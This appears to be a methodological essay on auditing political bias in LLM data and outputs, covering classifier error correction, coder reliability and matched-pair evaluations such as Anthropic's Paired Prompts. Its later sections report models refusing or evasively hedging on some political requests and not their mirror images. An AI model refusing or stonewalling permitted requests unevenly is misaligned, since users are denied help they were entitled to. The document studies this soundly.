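A classifier can miss political documents, and it can label neutral documents as political. Recall is the share of truly left-leaning (or right-leaning) documents that it finds. If f is the share of neutral documents that it wrongly labels left, then approximately

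true left = (labelled left − f × neutral documents) / recall

The same formula works for the right. It ignores documents that the classifier puts on the opposite side, which are a smaller problem.

On the audit's validation documents, the classifier's recall was 0.81 for left-leaning documents and 0.89 for right-leaning ones. If there are no false positives, the SFT sample contains 3,289 / 0.81 ≈ 4,060 left-leaning documents and 523 / 0.89 ≈ 588 right-leaning ones. The left-to-right ratio rises from 6.3 to 6.9 because the classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning documents.

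False positives have a much larger effect. About 141,000 documents in the sample were neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled 0.5% of them left, those roughly 706 documents would make up more than a fifth of all the left labels. Removing them would reduce the uncorrected ratio to 2,583 / 523, or about 4.9.

| Neutral documents wrongly labelled left | Neutral documents wrongly labelled right | Ratio before recall correction | Ratio after recall correction |
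|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 0% | 0.1% | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The right-leaning count is especially sensitive to misclassification because it is so small. An error rate of one in a thousand would account for 141 of the 523 right-leaning documents. False positives could therefore have made the left's lead look either larger or smaller than it is.

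Eliminating the imbalance would take an error rate of about 2% on the left and none on the right, which would mean that more than four fifths of the left-leaning labels were wrong. That seems very unlikely for current language models, so I trust the direction of the result but not the second digit of the ratio.

### Why the validation sets leave the error rate uncertain

An ordinary test might use 500 left-leaning, 500 neutral and 500 right-leaning documents. At an error rate of 0.5%, the classifier would wrongly label only two or three of the neutral documents as left, and its accuracy would look excellent. The SFT sample has more than 40 neutral documents for every left-leaning one, so the same rate produces hundreds of errors.

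The audit's validation documents also differ from chatbot data, and one set, NewsLean, consists of news articles. In an earlier version of the audit, a single Llama model wrongly labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles in this set as left-leaning. At that rate, about 20,000 documents in the SFT sample would be wrongly labelled left-leaning, six times as many as the newer classifier labelled left in total. Even if every one of the newer classifier's left labels is wrong, its rate of this error on SFT data can't be above about 2.3%.

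A lower rate on chat data makes sense, because most neutral training documents, unlike many neutral news articles, aren't about politics. The researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents from the six corpora into topics. The largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, and only 658 documents were mainly about government and elections. A classifier is unlikely to mistake code for progressive writing. Mistakes seem more likely on the 964 documents about mental health support and the 674 about identity and culture.

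The second validation set contains 200 pretraining documents, which two people labelled with reasonably good agreement. The researchers picked documents close in meaning to statements about policy, which was a sensible way to find enough political text but left out most of the neutral material that matters here. The set is also too small to measure an error rate below 1%. If a classifier makes no errors on n documents, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/n, so a classifier that made no errors on 200 neutral documents could still have an error rate of about 1.5%.

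The rule for combining the two models makes false positives more likely, since a document counts as left if one model mistakenly labels it left and the other labels it neutral. If each model wrongly labelled 0.3% of neutral documents as left, but never the same documents, the combined rate would be 0.6%. Requiring both models to agree would reduce these errors but miss more political documents. An auditor could report the ratio under both rules, and a large difference would suggest that the result depends heavily on borderline documents.

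Recall may not carry over to chatbot data either. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* reports that existing classifiers perform poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on. The audit used general-purpose language models, which may adapt better, but a few hundred news articles and web pages are not enough to show that.

People could check for false positives with little work by reading 300 of the documents labelled left and 300 of those labelled right, drawn at random from the SFT sample. If 240 of the first group and 270 of the second were labelled correctly, the corrected counts would be 2,631 left and 471 right, a ratio of 5.6. This avoids having to estimate a tiny error rate among 141,000 neutral documents.

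Missed documents are harder to find. With a recall of 0.81, about 770 left-leaning documents would be mixed in with the neutral ones, or roughly five in every thousand. Readers would need to check many thousands of random documents to estimate that number well. They could save time by concentrating on documents that mention policies or politicians, as long as they also sampled some of the rest.

### The check by news outlet

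The researchers also checked the pretraining results without classifying any text, by matching the source web addresses that many documents retain to a list of news outlets with known political leanings. In three pretraining corpora, left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9%, 84.6% and 79.9% of the documents from outlets with a lean.

This supports the direction of the pretraining result, but most outlets on the list lean left. An earlier version of the audit compensated by giving less weight to documents from the more common type of outlet. Olmo 2's pretraining data contained 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, so left-leaning outlets accounted for 84% of the total. Weighting reduced their share to 59%.

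The unweighted percentage describes the text that a model processed, and the weighted one indicates whether the corpus contains more text from left-leaning outlets than their share of the list would predict. A developer checking whether a web filter favoured one side would need the weighted percentage, though it still doesn't account for some outlets publishing far more than others.

An outlet's reputation is also a crude guide to the politics of its articles. A left-leaning newspaper publishes weather forecasts, football results and sometimes a conservative columnist. Matched documents can also be rare, and in one corpus right-leaning outlets accounted for only 0.02% of the sample.

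The biggest limitation for fine-tuning data is that the check doesn't apply to it, because an answer that GPT-4.1 wrote for an SFT dataset doesn't come from a news outlet. The imbalance is largest in the SFT and DPO data, where the classifier's labels are the only evidence for it.

### Human values instead of left and right

In an earlier audit, *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted preference data by human values instead of left-right labels. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for work on human values and grouped what they found into seven categories, including information seeking, wisdom, civility, well-being, and justice and rights. Five researchers used the categories to label 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF. The team then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on those labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, WebGPT Comparisons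 and Alpaca GPT-4.

Practical information and general knowledge dominated all three datasets. Justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of texts in HH-RLHF, 0.17% in Alpaca and 0.04% in WebGPT (about eight of 19,578). Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets underrepresent civic and "prosocial" values, and they worry about models trained on few examples of those values.

The rare-category problem affects these figures too. The human coders put 3.12% of their HH-RLHF examples under justice and rights, almost twice the classifier's share for the full dataset. Either their examples weren't typical or the classifier missed many cases. People also checked 500 of the classifier's labels and agreed with 84% of them. But if those labels were drawn at random from HH-RLHF, only about nine would have concerned justice and rights.

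The chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF had almost identical distributions of values (33.84% and 33.71% for wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% each for justice and rights). This similarity is weak evidence that the labels are even-handed, because it is mostly a product of the method. Each text contains the whole conversation, and the two versions differ only in the assistant's final reply. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a longer conversation it would have received exactly the same words for both versions.

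Even without the cutoff, many of the categories describe what the user asked for. For example, Obi and colleagues class a question about how to lose ten pounds quickly as well-being. Two competing answers to that question would probably get the same label, even if one was better.

A value taxonomy can show which kinds of subject a dataset neglects, but not which political side it favours, because both sides appeal to the same values. An answer defending a woman's right to an abortion and one defending a fetus's right to life both belong under justice and rights. So do arguments for racial equality and for property rights. The size of the justice and rights category also doesn't measure how much political text the dataset contains, since an argument about tax rates could easily fall under knowledge.

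Comparing the two responses in each pair is more informative than comparing two columns of labels. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels examined Olmo 3's DPO data this way. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between the responses in a pair and how closely that difference matched patterns associated with particular values. Without training a model on the pairs, they predicted which values DPO would strengthen or weaken, with a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. Safety-related values, for example, strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO.

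A similar test for politics would need an internal pattern that distinguishes left-leaning from right-leaning answers on the same subject. If the pattern instead distinguished climate change from gun rights, the test would conflate subject with political leaning, as the document counts do.

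## Agreement between coders and what it proves

The audit of Olmo 3's data tested its classifier against labels from people, so its ratios are only as good as those labels. Researchers usually check human labels by having two or more coders label the same texts independently and measuring how much they agree, which is called reliability. If coders often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. But agreement doesn't prove they are right, because people with similar politics or the same flawed instructions can make the same mistakes.

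### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders sort 1,000 documents from a fine-tuning dataset into political and non-political:

| | Coder B: political | Coder B: non-political | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: political | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Coder A: non-political | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of documents that get the same label from both coders, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. This is less than two percentage points above chance, because two people who called 3% of documents political at random, without reading them, would agree on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.18%.

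Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.31

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The low value makes sense because when one coder called a document political, the other agreed only a third of the time.

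Kappa suits two coders who label the same documents with unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle more coders, missing labels and ordered scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different coders gave the same document. D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. With unordered categories, a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0, so alpha for the table is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0582, again about 0.31. On a seven-point scale from very left to very right, researchers often use the squared distance between the two labels, so a 3 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36.

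Percent agreement can also be misleading when some categories are common. *Day 3*, a set of teaching slides on content analysis, gives an example in which two coders agree on six of ten items but alpha is only 0.095.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each category is. Say 12 of the 1,000 documents are truly political, and each coder independently recognises 90% of political documents and mislabels 2% of the others. This gives almost exactly the table above. If the same coders, with the same accuracy, label 1,000 documents of which half are political, their agreement falls to 89% but kappa rises to 0.78. A good kappa from a sample rich in political text therefore doesn't carry over to a dataset where such text is rare.

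Rare categories also make kappa imprecise. The table's kappa of 0.31 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.21, even with 1,000 documents, because both coders called 950 of them non-political.

### From a codebook to published labels

Coding starts with a written codebook that defines each label and explains how to handle hard cases. For chatbot responses, it should cover refusals, partisan speeches that the user asked for, and answers that use the term "death tax" while defending the tax. It should also have separate questions for slant and stance, or each coder will have to decide alone which one matters more.

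Coders then practise on documents outside the final sample and discuss their disagreements. If agreement is too low, researchers usually revise the categories, retrain the coders and start again with new documents (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015, *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*). The documents must be new because coders who have just discussed a document will probably agree on it even if the codebook is no clearer.

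For the real measurement, at least two coders label the same documents without consulting each other. If coding everything twice is too expensive, a reasonable minimum is to double-code a random sample of several hundred documents, plus extra documents from any rare category. For preference data, the coders shouldn't know which response was chosen or which model wrote it. Someone who knows that annotators rejected an answer may look harder for bias in it, which would create a false link between slant and rejection.

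A third person should then settle the disagreements. Publishing the original labels next to the final ones is worthwhile, because the final labels alone don't show which documents the coders disagreed on. Reliability figures should cover each category separately, since the average can be good even when coders barely agree on one category.

### The validation sets behind the Olmo 3 audit

The audit described in the previous section, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), used two sets of human labels. For one set, two coders read 200 pretraining documents and recorded whether each supported, opposed or was neutral on eight policy issues.

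| Policy issue | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.483 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.539 |
| Liberal society | 0.552 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.623 |
| Law and order | 0.658 |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.696 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 0.801 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.887 |
| Average | 0.655 |

Ceron and colleagues consider the average agreement good for such a subjective task, which seems fair. But agreement was third-lowest on liberal society, the issue on which far more of Olmo 2's SFT documents took a position than on any other. The largest imbalance in the stance counts is therefore on one of the issues that people found hardest to code consistently.

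Reporting these kappas to three decimals also overstates their precision. Depending on the issue, between 132 and 174 of the 200 documents ended up as neutral. If 85% were neutral on financial policy, a kappa of 0.483 would mean that the coders agreed on about 86% of the documents, and kappa's margin of error would be roughly ±0.18. Environmental protection is clearly easier to code than financial policy, but the order of the four lowest-scoring issues could be due to chance.

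One coder was a master's student in data science, and the other was an author of the paper with long experience researching political leaning. The coder with more experience in political science, apparently the author, settled the disagreements. If the author never adopted the student's label when they disagreed, the final labels are the author's own, and the student's work affected the kappas but not the labels used to test the classifier.

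The other set consists of news articles, which two experts with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as political science rated from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). An undergraduate settled their disagreements. Ceron and colleagues counted scores up to 3 as left, 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral, and 5 and above as right. Bringing in a third person was good practice, but it meant that the least qualified of the three decided the hardest articles. The paper gives no agreement figure for this set. The classifier missed 41% of the left-leaning articles, and without an agreement figure we can't tell how many of the missed articles the experts had also disagreed on.

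The news coders had instructions to consider which issues an article covered, because some issues attract more attention from left-wing or right-wing politicians. Two coders who follow this rule may agree that an even-handed article about climate change leans left. Their labels would be reliable, but like the phrase indices, they would partly measure subject matter, and no agreement figure could reveal this.

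### How coders can agree and be wrong together

Grimmer and colleagues prove that agreement guarantees very little about accuracy. When there are more than two categories, any level of agreement is compatible with any level of accuracy for either coder, because two people can make the same mistakes. If coders are equally accurate in every category, their agreement rate a caps their average accuracy at (1 + a) / 2. Coders who agree on 96% of documents can then be at most 98% accurate on average, but agreement alone does not guarantee any minimum accuracy.

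In many fields, researchers treat agreement of about 70–80% as satisfactory and then ignore the remaining errors. Grimmer and colleagues show how these errors can distort estimates, using an example in which 70% of documents truly belong to one category. A coder who is right 80% of the time in both categories will put 62% of documents there, and one who is right 90% of the time will put 66% there. The average is 64%, and coding more documents won't bring it closer to 70%. Mistakes move more documents out of the larger category than into it because it contains more documents to misclassify. If 70% of a dataset's partisan responses leaned left, these coders would understate the imbalance even if they had no political bias.

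Grimmer and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of one number. They assume the two coders are as accurate as their agreement allows, which gives a range of about 70% to 76% in the example. This is better than ignoring the errors, but the assumption excludes the case that matters most for political labels, in which coders share a mistaken view.

Nearly every manifesto in the Comparative Manifesto Project, the best-known database of party positions, was coded only once, by one person, so researchers long had no way to check agreement. In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to recode sample manifestos, then compared the results with one another and with the project's own reference coding. They found serious and systematic misclassification, showed how it affects the project's left-right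 scale, and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

Coders' beliefs about parties are one source of shared error. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They replaced the real party names with a randomly chosen party name or none. The Greens' name made the odds of a more pro-immigration label about 2.6 times as high, while the radical-right Freedom Party's name roughly halved those odds. The names of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect. Party names seem to have most affected how coders labeled ambiguous statements.

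This doesn't show that left-wing and right-wing coders label texts differently, since coders of every persuasion may believe the same things about the Greens. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of coders' own politics with about 2,000 participants in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Some read clear statements, such as a party's call to make immigration more difficult, and others read vague ones, such as "many immigrants are crossing our borders". Each statement named either a party or just "X".

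Nearly everyone identified the position in the clear statements, and people further from a party ideologically were no worse at this overall. With vague statements, ideology sometimes mattered, but the effects were small and differed between the two countries. Replacing the party's name with "X" reduced the share of people who read a position into a vague statement from 85% to 80%, but it did not remove the effect of ideology in either country.

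I don't expect liberal and conservative coders to disagree much about whether a response supports a higher minimum wage. They are more likely to disagree about whether a response is biased or which side it favours, because they have to infer more. Hiding party names would help a little with those judgments, but it can also remove information that a reader needs.

### Party cues and partisan error in language models

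Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Each model labelled all 200 statements with each party's name attached and with no party named. Adding the Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the Freedom Party's made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

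Over ten runs on the same statements, the Llama models' alpha with themselves was close to 1, but the four models' average alpha with human coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. Near-perfect agreement between two runs of one model therefore shows only that the model is consistent.

Reacting to a party name isn't always a mistake. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a promise to "take care of the situation with the immigrants", which probably means different things from different parties. They also found no consistent difference between parties on a set of mostly less divisive statements. Newer models may behave differently, but this is easy to check by changing the party names in a few hundred responses and counting how many labels change.

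Models can also make partisan errors on ordinary news. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) had four models classify articles on five subjects as left, centre or right, then compared the number of errors in each direction. A score of +1 would mean that every counted error was to the right, and −1 that every one was to the left.

| Subject | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
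|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.48 |
| Race and racism | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.61 | −0.09 |
| Immigration | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.12 | +0.23 |
| LGBT issues | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21 | +0.27 |
| Abortion | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.20 |

Three of the models made mostly rightward errors on elections and mostly leftward errors on race, and both results were statistically significant. A single accuracy figure wouldn't show this difference. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument about language models as coders. Qwen's errors would probably make a dataset look further left than it is if its political prompts were mostly about race, and further right if they were mostly about elections.

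The size of these scores calls for some caution because the paper defines leftward and rightward errors differently. It counts a right-leaning article labelled centre as a leftward error, but doesn't count a left-leaning article labelled centre as a rightward error. A model that overuses the centre label will therefore seem to err to the left. Gemini used the centre label most and has the most leftward score on race, so part of that score may come from the definition.

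Zhang, Mao and Cambria also found that Qwen and DeepSeek made such similar errors on race, immigration and abortion that a statistical test detected no difference between them. Two models from different companies may therefore provide much less evidence than two independent coders would. The Olmo 3 audit's pairing of Qwen with Gemma may be better, but their agreement still wouldn't prove that a label is right.

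### A politically mixed panel

Recruiting coders from both sides makes it possible to look for shared political error. What matters is the direction of their disagreements as well as the number. Suppose a liberal and a conservative coder each decide whether 400 responses lean left:

| | Conservative: leans left | Conservative: doesn't lean left |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal: leans left | 85 | 15 |
| Liberal: doesn't lean left | 45 | 255 |

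They agree on 85% of responses and kappa is 0.64, about the same as the average in Ceron and colleagues' stance coding. But in 45 of the 60 disagreements, only the conservative thought that the response leaned left. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement:

z = (45 − 15) / √(45 + 15) ≈ 3.9

The liberal coder labeled 25% of responses as left-leaning, and the conservative coder labeled 32.5% that way. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a gap this large would occur about once in 10,000 trials. Two liberal coders might have agreed more often, which would have given a higher kappa but a less trustworthy estimate.

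The difference could still be personal. Perhaps this conservative tends to call things left-leaning and would do so whatever their politics. Finding out requires several coders per side. Three liberals and three conservatives can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even a perfect split by politics, in either direction, would arise by chance one time in ten. With four coders per side there are 70 divisions, and the chance falls to about 3%.

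If the gap is political, I would report the result separately for each group. For example, liberal coders might find 100 left-leaning and 60 right-leaning responses, while conservative coders find 130 and 45. Content asymmetry is then +0.25 by the liberals' labels and +0.49 by the conservatives'. Both sets of labels show a left lean, and that conclusion is much more reliable than either number. I would not average the two to +0.37, because that would imply more precision than the labels have.

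### Correcting model labels with a human-coded sample

People can't read every response in a large dataset, but they can measure how far a model's labels are off. In the notation of Grimmer and colleagues, the observed shares y are related to the true shares π by

y = Eπ, so π = E⁻¹y

where E is a table of the probabilities that a coder gives each label to a document of each true type. The correction for recall and false positives in the previous section is a simplified version of this. It works only if the error rates in E also hold for the dataset at hand. The news results are a warning here, because error rates measured on election articles would push an estimate for articles about race in the wrong direction.

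A safer approach is to have people code a random sample of the dataset itself:

corrected share = model's share in the full dataset + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 60% of 100,000 political responses as left-leaning, and human coders then label a random sample of 1,000. The model labelled 610 of the sample as left-leaning. The coders reject 100 of those and add 30 that the model missed, which leaves 540. The model's share of the sample is 61% and the coders' is 54%, so the corrected figure for the full dataset is 7 percentage points lower than the model's 60%, or 53%.

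Although the model's labels were wrong by 7 points, using them reduces the margin of error from 3.1 points, for the 1,000 human labels alone, to about 2.2. Getting the same precision without the model would take nearly 2,000 human labels. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) cites a general method of this kind, prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023.

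The cost is manageable. Ceron and colleagues' student took 22 hours, at 15 euros an hour, to code 200 documents on eight issues. At that pace, 1,000 documents would take 110 hours and cost 1,650 euros per coder, and asking only one question per document should be quicker. Their 200 documents weren't a random sample, so they couldn't be used for this correction.

When left- and right-leaning documents are rare, coders can read a larger share of the documents the model labelled left or right than of those it labelled neutral, as long as the auditor weights each document by the number it represents. If coders read one in 500 of the documents labelled neutral, each left-leaning document they find there counts as 500.

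The correction brings the model's estimate into line with the human coders' judgement, including any bias they share. In the earlier example, the corrected estimate would have moved towards 25% if only liberals had coded the 400 responses, and towards 32.5% if only conservatives had. The mixed panel should therefore also code the sample used for the correction.

### When disagreement should stay in the data

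Whether a disagreement is an error depends on what the coders were asked. If a response recommends raising the minimum wage and a coder marks it as opposing an increase, the coder has made a mistake. But if the coders are asked which of two answers about the minimum wage is better, a liberal and a conservative can read both correctly and still prefer different ones, and discussing the codebook won't resolve that disagreement.

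van der Velden and colleagues draw a related distinction between research on what a text's author expressed and research on how an audience understands it. The first kind calls for clear definitions and thorough training, and the second needs a varied group of readers whose differences stay in the data. An audit of political leaning mostly belongs to the first kind. Collecting preferences is closer to the second, since the purpose is to learn what people want from a chatbot.

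Replacing individual preferences with a majority vote can increase label asymmetry. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the left-leaning response in every contrast pair. Left-leaning responses would win 60% of the time with one annotator per pair, 68% with a majority vote among five, and about 98% with a majority vote among 101. The annotators' views are the same in all three cases, but DPO would push the model much further left with the larger votes. Any report of label asymmetry should therefore state the number of annotators per pair and the method of combining their choices.

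Some disagreements about preferences come from mistakes. An annotator may click the wrong button, or choose an answer without noticing that it misstates the current minimum wage. Showing annotators some of the same pairs a few weeks later, with the order of the responses reversed, would help identify careless choices. If someone picks the other response the second time, the original label is weak evidence of their values. If liberals and conservatives each repeat their choices and still differ, the dataset should record both preferences, along with each annotator's politics.

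## Testing left and right with matched pairs

Coders may agree that a response leans left only because it is about climate change. A matched pair avoids this by keeping the subject the same. Suppose one user asks for a 300-word essay in favour of raising the minimum wage, and another asks for one against it. If the first user gets a confident essay with three statistics and the second gets two vague paragraphs and a warning, the difference can't be due to the subject.

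A good pair keeps the task, length and tone fixed and reverses only the political direction. If the pair consists of responses, they should also match in quality. Pairs can also be short statements, as in TwinViews, which researchers use to test reward models. The auditor then compares the two sides on measures such as whether the model complied, how many caveats it added, or how often annotators chose the response.

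### The mean within-pair difference

For pair i, let T_iL be the score of the left-leaning version and T_iR the score of the right-leaning version. The estimator is the average difference over n pairs:

D = (1/n) × Σ_i (T_iL − T_iR)

If T is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, a D of −0.05 means that left-leaning requests were refused 5 percentage points less often than right-leaning ones. The margin of error is 1.96 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. When several pairs share a topic, the auditor should bootstrap by topic.

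Subtracting one score in a matched pair from the other removes whatever the topic contributes to both. Suppose a model writes 600 words about health care and 300 about guns, whichever side the user takes. If 80 of 100 left-leaning users ask about health care and 80 of 100 right-leaning users ask about guns, left-leaning users get 540 words on average and right-leaning users get 360. A matched comparison gives a difference of zero on both topics. A phrase count over the whole dataset would still mix the users' choice of topic with the model's treatment of each side.

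D can be zero even if a model treats people unfairly on every topic, because an advantage for the left on abortion can cancel an advantage for the right on taxes. Many evaluations therefore count the pairs with a noticeable difference in either direction. But two responses always differ a little, so this count will include some pairs even if the model is fair. It needs to be compared with the same count for pairs in which the politics doesn't change.

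### The turnabout test

Psychologists used this design on people long before it was applied to chatbots. In *Political Psychology or Politicized Psychology* (1994), Philip Tetlock proposed a version for researchers that became known as the turnabout test. A researcher who likes a finding about conservatives imagines the same study with liberals instead, and considers whether the evidence would still seem good enough.

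In some experiments, participants evaluate the same information, but its political implications are reversed for half of them. Ditto, Liu and colleagues pooled 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019). Participants rated information more favourably when it suited their politics. This bias was about equally strong on both sides, with an average correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

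Baron and Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the experimenters' choice of issues and materials tended to hide differences between the sides. They also argued that it makes no sense to call a judgement biased without a standard of accuracy, since someone with good grounds for a belief should doubt a study that contradicts it. Ditto and colleagues answered that the experiments covered central political conflicts and that they had selected the experiments whose results were least likely to be explained by such well-grounded doubt.

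Both objections matter for chatbots. Whoever picks the pairs can make a model look fairer or less fair, and equal treatment of two claims is a poor goal if one of them is false.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) introduced the fullest published example, an automated test of models called Paired Prompts. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, writing a funny story, or finding research that supports a position.

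The test measures even-handedness, how often responses acknowledge opposing perspectives, and how often the model refuses. Even-handedness means that both requests get similarly helpful responses, with comparable depth, evidence and engagement. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", and a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least one half.

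As of November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of responses, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9% of requests, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

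The top four models are too close to rank. If all 1,350 pairs were independent, the margin of error for a score of 95% would be about 1.2 points. But each topic supplies nine pairs, and if those nine always passed or failed together, the margin would be about 3.5 points. Llama 4's score is clearly lower either way. The set-up also differed between models, since Claude ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these can make an appreciable difference.

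A bigger limitation here is that the headline score doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama 4's uneven pairs could all favour the left, all favour the right, or be a mixture. However, the grader records which response was better, so anyone who reruns the test can score each pair +1, 0 or −1 and compute D.

### Where the graders disagreed

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade responses to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements, more than the 85% agreement Anthropic observed between people in a similar exercise. Cohen's kappa was only 0.55 because most pairs were even-handed, which made chance agreement high.

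The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, or in which both responses were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed these pairs. Claude's stricter reading seems better, because a user who asks for an argument and is told only that the issue is complex hasn't received the same help as a user who gets the argument.

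### Equal help with unequal framing

Two responses can be equally helpful and still differ in how they present each side. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Anthropic's pairs and on 50 topic pairs of their own, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. For their own pairs, a judge looked for 38 techniques, such as selective caveats, and rated each pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias.

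GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's measure but 38% on consistent framing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and 40.5%. The framing figures are averages of three-point ratings, not the percentage of pairs that passed. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings when asked to, but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticised particular governments, movements and interpretations instead.

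The low scores may partly reflect the choice of pairs, since Islam and Christianity are not left-wing and right-wing versions of the same thing. But studies clearly need to report framing and helpfulness together, because a model can get a good framing score by being equally evasive with everyone. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude models, framing became more consistent and helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

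Other researchers have reused the design for training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, describes 3,240 new prompt pairs in Anthropic's categories.

### The same requests in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's grading method to 11 models in 16 languages. The models wrote passages for and against positions on 14 topics. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs and found 14.5% of them uneven. The tested model gave more help to the side in favour in 13.4% of all pairs, and to the side against in 1.2%.

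Between 60% and 75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. Models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for one, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and refused 2.86 times as often. Three models produced 84% of the refusals, though, so the refusal gap is weak evidence about the other eight.

The side in favour isn't always left-wing, since the positions also included security measures, defence operations and national identity, which conservatives often support. Models may be better at arguing for things than against them, which could explain part of the result but not its concentration on three topics where the left is usually in favour.

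The choice of grader greatly changed the overall figure. On 2,419 pairs that several models graded, Gemini rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2%. Amayuelas and colleagues read 12 of the disagreements and agreed with Gemini in 11. In some of them, the response had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. The graders agreed on which topics were worst and which side got more help, so those findings are more reliable than the overall figure of 14.5%.

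The researchers also had each model write neutral passages and measured where they fell between its own arguments for and against. The prompt's language explained 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model only 12%. But 88% of the total variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model. An auditor therefore needs several wordings of each matched pair and shouldn't assume that a result in English holds in Thai.

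### Swapping the countries in a conflict

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) applies matched pairs to international conflicts. In one scenario, set in 2028, Russian forces bomb an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. The matched version swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. Depending on the prompt, the model has to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker, or defend the target.

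The study covered seven models and 5,600 prompt pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the responses in each pair on framing, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and attribution of responsibility. It scored the difference on each dimension from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 for identical treatment to 15.

To measure how much two responses differ when the countries stay the same, the researchers reworded only the opening line of some prompts. Those pairs scored 2.54 on average, while swapping the countries in the same scenarios gave 3.78. So about two thirds of the raw score was not due to the countries. The researchers also compared rival countries with fictional ones and with peaceful neighbours such as France and Germany. All seven models were less consistent about the rivals, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

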